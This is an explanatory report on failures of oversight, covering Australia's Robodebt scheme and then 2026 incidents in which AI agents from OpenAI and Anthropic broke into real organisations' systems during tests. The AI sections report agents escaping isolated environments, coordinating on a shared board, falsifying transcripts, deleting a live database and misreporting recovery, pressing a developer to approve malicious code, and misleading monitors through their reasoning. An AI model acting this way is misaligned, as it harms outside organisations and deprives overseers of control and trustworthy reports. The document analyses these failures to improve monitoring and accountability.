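Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits, often when they owed nothing. It began with pilot programs in 2015, and the government gave up its central method in November 2019. The bodies that examined Robodebt depended on two government departments for information, much as the FAA had depended on Boeing for information about MCAS. Human Services ran the payments through Centrelink, its benefits agency, and Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law.

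The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the warnings that the departments responsible for the scheme received from lawyers, Centrelink staff, an ombudsman and a tribunal.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often show only what an employer paid over a whole year. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's copy of the commission's overview, describes how the scheme used these records to calculate debts. Software compared them with the income a recipient had declared. If the figures differed, Human Services told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the software spread the employer's total evenly over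 the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit and raised a debt, with a 10% penalty.

Suppose a hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A woman earns $1,400 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. Her employer reports $18,200 for the year.

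| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,400 | $0 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Averaged income | $700 | $700 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $200 | $200 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $300 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $3,900, or $4,290 with the penalty. If she goes online and correctly confirms that she earned $18,200, she still gets the debt. Human Services did not warn people that it would average the total they confirmed.

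Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, or if the employer gives the exact dates of a steady job. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Before Robodebt, officials had averaged income only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other evidence that the income was regular, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. In 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed. This was a strong reason not to use averaging without other evidence, although the figure does not show how large the errors were.

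### What was left for staff to do

Matching tax and benefit records was not new. The main change was in what happened after the software found a difference.

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | 866,857 reviews planned, covering three financial years |
| Choice of cases | Largest differences and strongest signs of overpayment | Nearly any difference the software found |
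| Who looked for evidence | A compliance officer, who checked the file, contacted the recipient and could require details from the employer | The recipient |
| If the recipient did not explain the difference | The officer asked the employer | The software averaged the income |

From September 2016 Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. At the earlier rate, the planned reviews would have taken 43 years. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the notices did not include a phone number for the compliance team, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website.

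Recipients therefore had to do the checking, but were badly placed to do it. Human Services asked about earnings up to five years old, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It also sent letters to old addresses. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department, so managers could expect averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

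### The lawyers' advice

In late 2014, Social Services' lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. LSJ, a journal for lawyers, reports that there is no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 Social Services sent Human Services its objections to a draft of the proposal. A manager at Human Services then removed every reference to averaging and to the need for new legislation.

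The brief that Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed in February mentioned that legislation would be necessary, and he agreed that the departments should work on it. By March that warning had been dropped, and the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that the manager had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

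The committee could have rejected the scheme, but its papers hid the method. Social Services had the legal advice and saw the final proposal, so it could have asked how Human Services would calculate debts without averaging. The royal commission accepted that a deputy secretary at Social Services did not know that averaging was still part of the plan, but concluded that she had avoided enquiring too closely because Human Services resisted the advice and the minister wanted the proposal to go ahead.

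### The staff

Centrelink staff could see that the debts were wrong. Throughout 2016, briefings for the minister for human services omitted their concerns and reported record numbers of reviews. On 10 January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker described the errors to a journalist. The worker complained that the software sometimes counted the same income twice and that officers could not check its results against evidence the recipient or employer had already supplied, according to extracts from the commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

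Alan Tudge, then the minister, dictated comments for the journalist in less than 15 minutes, none of which addressed incorrect debts. He did ask the head of his department to call him that day about the allegations. A media statement dismissed the claims as incorrect, but the department introduced a manual check, which the commission took as a tacit admission that some of the concerns were justified.

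The worker who complained wanted the scheme changed, but officers could not correct even a single case when the file contained proof of the error. Before Robodebt, officers had started by checking the file.

### The Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received many about Robodebt and opened an inquiry in January 2017. Like the Dutch Ombudsman in the childcare benefits scandal, he could recommend changes but not order them. He could compel departments to hand over documents, with penalties for refusal. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* notes that his office only asked for them, apparently trusting officials to respond in good faith.

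Social Services first sent the Ombudsman a new opinion by one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging "as a last resort" and cited no law. The royal commission found that the lawyer had written it under pressure. When the Ombudsman's office asked about earlier advice, Social Services sent the 2014 opinion. It said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data, but the plan had always let them do so. Officials withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the lawyers had been asked about the same method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

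In his April 2017 report, the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, criticised the scheme's planning, usability and communication with recipients, but accepted that it could calculate debts accurately, according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). He left out a passage his office had drafted on whether averaging was lawful. The royal commission concluded that the inquiry "did more harm than good", as The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report to critics as proof that the scheme was legal.

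It is unclear how much of this was the departments' fault. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman, told the royal commission that the office would have publicly called for an end to the scheme if it had received the legal advice. She had just seen emails from 2014 that were new to her, but she also knew by then how the scheme had ended. By the end of its own inquiry, the office had the 2014 opinion and a newer one that contradicted it, which was enough to report that the legal question was open, though not to settle it.

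The Ombudsman asked again in 2018 whether averaging was lawful, and Human Services persuaded the office to leave the question out of its next report. That report (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019) found significant progress on the eight recommendations from 2017, which concerned usability, transparency and fairness. The month before it was published, government solicitors had told Human Services that averaging could not prove a debt. Carrying out all eight recommendations would have made the system clearer and more convenient, but it would still have collected money that people did not owe.

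### The tribunal

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and that the method was unlawful. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. It replied in writing, but left out two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

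Justice Kyrou's speech on the reforms that followed, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), counted 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 others that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. The count is unusually useful because inquiries seldom report the decisions that favoured the department. Nearly four in five of all the decisions counted went against the department, although some came after the government had abandoned the method, too late to serve as warnings.

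The department corrected the individual debts but went on averaging other recipients' income, arguing that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. It could do this because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. In later cases, the department should have told the tribunal about Carney's ruling, but it did not. It could also have appealed to the second level, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 the department received internal advice not to appeal one case because an appeal would bring averaging into public view and might undermine the scheme.

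The law required the head of Social Services to take account of tribunal decisions, but nobody passed on the adverse ones. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission she had not read Carney's ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, which the staff could clearly have read alongside their other work. The problem was that nobody had the job of noticing when many decisions made the same point.

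In mid-2018 a further ruling, which relied on an article by Carney, led Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August the firm advised in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Social Services never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

### Why correcting cases did not correct the scheme

Outside the two departments, nobody had both the full facts and the power to stop Robodebt. The Ombudsman could comment on the whole scheme but had misleading information. Tribunal members understood the legal problem but could set aside only the debt in front of them. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the Council of State's new reading of the law in 2019 applied to every family. The two departments could have stopped averaging income at any time, but they had promised savings that depended on it.

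Accepting the tribunal's rulings one by one also cost the department very little. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, or roughly $1,960 each. If each of the 431 decisions had cancelled a debt of that size, the department would have lost about $840,000, or about 0.11% of the total refunded. Each successful appeal also ended the department's dispute with someone who understood the problem and was willing to fight it.

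The royal commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after being told they owed money. It found that some of the deaths may have prompted reviews of the individual cases, but none led either department to review the scheme as a whole.

### The Federal Court in 2019

Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. One of them, Madeleine Masterton, had a debt of $40,000. In March, government solicitors advised that averaging had no legal basis in her case. Human Services then gave its usual response to a challenge, recalculating the debt from other evidence and dropping it, so the court made no ruling. The solicitors had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a regular income.

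Deanna Amato's debt was $2,754. Centrelink had written to an old address, and she learned of the debt only when the government took her whole $1,709 tax refund, according to InnovationAus. Centrelink cancelled the debt in September, but her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid continued the test case. The government conceded days before the hearing in November 2019. The court then declared, with the agreement of both sides, that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

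The government had to defend averaging in public or concede, and it could not dismiss a Federal Court ruling as one tribunal member's opinion. Neither the law nor the evidence had changed much. The Solicitor-General's advice closely resembled what Social Services' lawyers had written nearly five years earlier. If Amato's case had ended when Centrelink cancelled her debt, the Solicitor-General's advice might still have stopped the scheme, but the Clayton Utz draft had by then gone unused for a year.

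On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone. In 2020 it agreed to refund what people had paid and to cancel the remaining debts, and it settled a class action.

### The commission's conclusions and the reforms

The royal commission, which a new government set up after the 2022 election, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It criticised officials for dishonesty and the institutions that should have stopped them, including the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, some only in principle. It placed ultimate responsibility on the previous government's ministers, which was politically convenient, but also acknowledged serious failings in the public service.

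A new Administrative Review Tribunal has replaced the old one. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal, explained that the new law requires the tribunal to publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and its president to report patterns of error to ministers and agencies. The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must normally take into account in similar cases.

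Kyrou believed that these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, since publishing Carney's ruling would by itself have given every later appellant an argument. But he conceded that the department could have avoided a ruling by the panel by settling the case, as Human Services did with Masterton. To make a ruling, the panel would then have needed an applicant who refused to settle, as Amato did.

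The commission also wanted officials to have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and his office to have direct access to departments' records. A 2024 bill would let his staff search those records remotely. Civil Liberties Australia objected that the Ombudsman would still be unable to decide complaints. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on the Ombudsman and on the budget process. The access matters more than the duty, because a duty to help is unlikely to stop officials who intend to mislead an investigator. But the Ombudsman's office already had the power to compel documents in 2017 and did not use it, so its staff will also need to be more suspicious.

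Under one of the budget recommendations, any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation must now go to ministers with the proposal. This would have given Cabinet the advice it lacked in 2015. The requirement costs almost nothing and lets ministers see the advice while they can still reject the proposal, before anyone receives a debt notice. It still depends on officials to disclose that the advice exists.

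The commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules. It also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated systems. Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits a government to little. Published rules would help outsiders find errors, but the Australian Council of Social Service had already explained the problem with averaging to the minister in December 2016. The proposed body would examine technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use, but the commission did not list lawfulness among its subjects or give it the power to suspend a system.

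## Supervision of AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Officials had years of warnings about Robodebt before they stopped averaging people's income. Staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. An AI agent uses tools to carry out many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little human input. A developer may run thousands of agents at once, so nobody approves each step. Staff supervise them roughly as a safety driver supervises a car, and the agents carry on until somebody intervenes.

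### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

During ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it builds into its products and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents that should have worked separately left messages for one another on a shared internal service. Some got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

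OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter rules and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

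The staff on call had paid attention and found the cause, but they seem to have treated the problem as a repairable fault in one service and given less thought to what the agents might do next. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

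The June alert may look clearer in hindsight, since nobody outside knows how many similar alerts the on-call staff handled in a normal week. The July discovery is harder to excuse, because an outsider with administrator control of a company's server would normally count as a serious breach.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a new alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure led its staff to investigate. The following day the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face learned from OpenAI that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

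### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

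That was roughly 14,000 messages a day. At ten seconds each, reading them would have taken about 39 hours, so five people could just about have kept up. Many messages used jargon that a newcomer could not have followed, but a lack of staff does not explain why nobody was reading the board.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so it cannot establish who at the company knew what. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the agreed start of the period, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The account of the warnings in May, June and early July therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

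OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

The outside review by Wijk and colleagues added to OpenAI's account. OpenAI wrote that its agents were trying to find the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The two reports also differ on whether supervisors can trust the records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify the agents' actions affected the logs its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The two statements may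 refer to different records, but an investigator would want to know which records were reliable.

### Anthropic and its testing firm

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and within a day it had found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

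An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two firms and says neither knew about the fault. Each apparently assumed that there was no internet access, and either could have found the fault by checking the connection before the tests began.

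They also had much longer to notice than the few seconds Uber's operator had, since the test runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched only some high-risk tests as they happened. It generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and its monitoring was weakest for tests run by outside firms.

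In August, while collecting transcripts for a METR investigation, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried eight times to quit. A configuration error prevented it from quitting, and it went on to break into a stranger's system. The run ended only when the model reached its usage limit. The attempts to quit were a clear warning, but nobody seems to have seen them.

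In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

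US congressman Greg Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed this. Anthropic gave the public account of how the two firms divided their duties, and said that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

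Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the task is solvable, and tell the model what is off limits. Testers should also monitor the model continuously, so that a person is alerted and the run ends if the model breaks the rules. These practices make responsibilities much clearer, but the testing firm still has to confirm that its own environment is safe. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its suppliers, and the value of the new practices will depend on those checks.

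In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a sealed environment would not have helped. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code. The agent was therefore trying to influence the person whose review was supposed to stop such code.

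### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from a different agency. OpenAI says it saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records.

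OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during the large review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, and then used an address for tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released in November, the agency's security team saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

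OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand the facts first and had learned that it should warn people even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he explained that OpenAI's staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts.

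| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | April onwards | January | 18 June |
| Supervision at the time | Security staff, who had seen earlier warnings | Mostly automated review of samples afterwards | Mostly automated review of samples afterwards | No known live monitoring |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, by 12 August |
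| Developer told the organisation | 20 July | 27 July, but could not yet reach one of the three | By 9 September | 10 September |

Most of these entries come from the developers. Hugging Face made its own disclosure, and the Australian documents confirm when OpenAI's email arrived and what officials did with it. No independent source has yet confirmed when staff at either developer first knew of each break-in.

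### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents write and run code on the user's computer, and many ask permission by default before changing files or running commands. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company thought that people stop paying close attention when they see so many prompts, which would be a form of automation complacency.

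The 93% figure alone cannot show this, and neither can a low override rate. A company could measure how many harmful requests people refuse by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous commands among the requests.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code work without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This could be sensible, but an interruption may only correct the agent's coding style, and the figures cover one company's product.

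In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had declared a freeze but relied only on an instruction to the agent not to change anything. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin published the exchanges. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

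Lemkin was attentive and noticed the damage himself. But his instruction did not take away the agent's ability to delete the database, and the deletion had already happened by the time he could object. Separating the databases would have protected him even if he had stopped watching.

### What replaces approval

Developers are now replacing some human approvals with automated ones. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks whether an action is safe enough to run without human approval. In Anthropic's own test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, this check missed 17%. Nobody has published a comparable figure for human reviewers, so it is impossible to say which is better. Anthropic also found that auto mode would have blocked two of its first three incidents. OpenAI has a similar feature for its coding agent, and says that in preliminary experiments it would have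 flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it was tested on.

Automated monitors can also be misled. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. This resembles automation bias, except that a machine rather than a person relied on another machine's account despite evidence against it. A monitor that sees only the actions might be harder to mislead this way, but it would miss useful warnings in the reasoning. Anthropic says its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours.

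Limits on access work even when nobody is watching, but only if somebody has checked them. OpenAI's agents got around their access limits, and Anthropic's agents had none. OpenAI now says it is adding independent layers of network controls and isolation, and using its own models to look for weaknesses in them.

Sampling takes little effort and works for common problems, but it can miss rare ones. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs had reached real organisations. A random sample of one run in ten would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of one in a hundred about a 6% chance. Even if the sample had included one, a reviewer would still have had to recognise what it showed.

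After the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed roughly 150 working years to check them at two minutes each, so using a model was the only practical choice. But this meant a model related to the ones under suspicion decided which transcripts people should review. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

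### Who answers the alarm

Automated monitors still depend on people to answer their alarms. OpenAI's new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. If the people on call cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

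The new rule about pausing is likely to matter more than the earlier alarm, because OpenAI's staff had found the message board two weeks before the attack and let the run continue. A day's notice would probably have been enough if someone had been willing to stop the test. Under the new rule, a run should stop unless somebody can justify continuing, whereas the June run continued by default. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

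That rule will be hard to keep if most alarms are false. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, which left the exercises in use too long. By spring 2026 it was producing exercises faster than its staff could check them. It froze changes for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the exercises and fixed those exercises before using them again. The freeze gave reviewers time, which few of the organisations with long queues of files had been willing to give.

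Monitors can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Someone therefore has to test regularly whether a monitor is running, as well as whether it catches anything. OpenAI says it will use automated probes for this. A safety group and a board committee, both part of OpenAI, sit above its engineers.

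### Reviews and hearings since October

METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

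Outside reviewers' access has varied considerably. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on the company's report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing. For the four break-ins, Anthropic has agreed to much wider access for an initial eight weeks, including permission for its employees to share confidential information. This access still depends on the company's consent, unlike the FAA's authority over Boeing.

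Improved results in later tests are also hard to interpret. In a simulation of one incident, Anthropic's newer models took the most harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested. If the models recognised the tests, a supervisor who relies on the results will expect better behaviour than the agents show in real use.

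Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they run, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government of another break-in within 48 hours. That was much faster than the 84 days it took to report the Medicare case, but the monitoring did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI is also spending more than $500,000 a day to search its past records, and has notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

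The Australian government is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome it. A duty to report promptly could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare break-in and its email. It would not have shortened the 55 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in, or the period of about seven months in which Anthropic did not know about its January case. To shorten those delays, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records that an inspector can check.

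## Responsibility, and the legal test of a real review

A duty to report incidents would show when an AI developer learned of a break-in, but courts and regulators would still have to decide whom to hold responsible. They have already done so in several of the older cases. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame tends to fall on the person nearest to a failure, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

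### Who took the blame

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them wrongly pulled the nose up. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Under the certification standards, the autopilot had worked correctly if it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so only the pilots could be judged to have failed.

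She also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. She thinks public perceptions can influence official decisions, but she leaves legal liability aside, so court outcomes are a harder test of her idea than the one she set herself.

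The Uber crash fits her account best. Within days, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but she did not rule out charges against the operator. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's prosecutor, Polk (2019), replied in a short letter that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no reasons, and she wrote more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on how Uber managed safety. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the operator would or should have seen.

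Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that after Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reports. The operator is so far the only person convicted over the failures in the Uber, Boeing, Dutch and Robodebt cases.

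She could have watched the road and braked, so she had more control than Elish's definition implies, and some of the blame was hers. But prosecutors cleared the company that designed her job before planning a detailed study of what she could have seen.

In the Boeing case, the government charged both the company and one employee. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, recommended to the FAA how much training pilots would need, and prosecutors accused him of misleading the agency about it. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud in March 2022 (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). A former FAA engineer quoted in AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* thought Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but called him a small tooth on a small cog and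 agreed with the verdict.

Boeing had admitted the conspiracy in January 2021, when prosecutors agreed to suspend the case in return for a $2.5 billion settlement, including a $243.6 million fine (Fortune, 2025). In May 2024 the government said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of independent monitor.

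The next deal had no independent monitor. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion, and they let the company choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). The total included $444.5 million for the victims' families, or about $1.3 million for each person killed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the case in November, in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025). O'Connor wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He called the government's fear of losing a trial "unserious" because prosecutors held a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive.

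But O'Connor could refuse the dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no proper reasons or neglected the families' legal rights. His review was nominal because, although he had the time, information and independence to judge the deal, he had no power to reject it for being a bad one. In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal either. The court refused a rehearing in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

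Families also brought civil cases. Samya Stumo was 24 when she died on the Ethiopian flight, and a Chicago jury awarded her relatives almost $50 million in damages from Boeing. In Democracy Now!'s *Meet Nadia Milleron*, Stumo's mother objects that a company can pay and then carry on as before.

### When the state pays

The Dutch data protection authority first fined the tax authority €2.75 million over nationality data. Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023) lists a second fine of €3.7 million, in April 2022, over a fraud register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening. The register held data on more than 244,000 people and mixed suspicions with proven fraud. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, €450,000 of the second fine was for failing to get the advice of the tax authority's own data protection officer while assessing the risks.

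No Dutch official went on trial. Prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority is part of the state and therefore immune from prosecution. The cabinet resigned the same month, which affected ministers more than either fine did.

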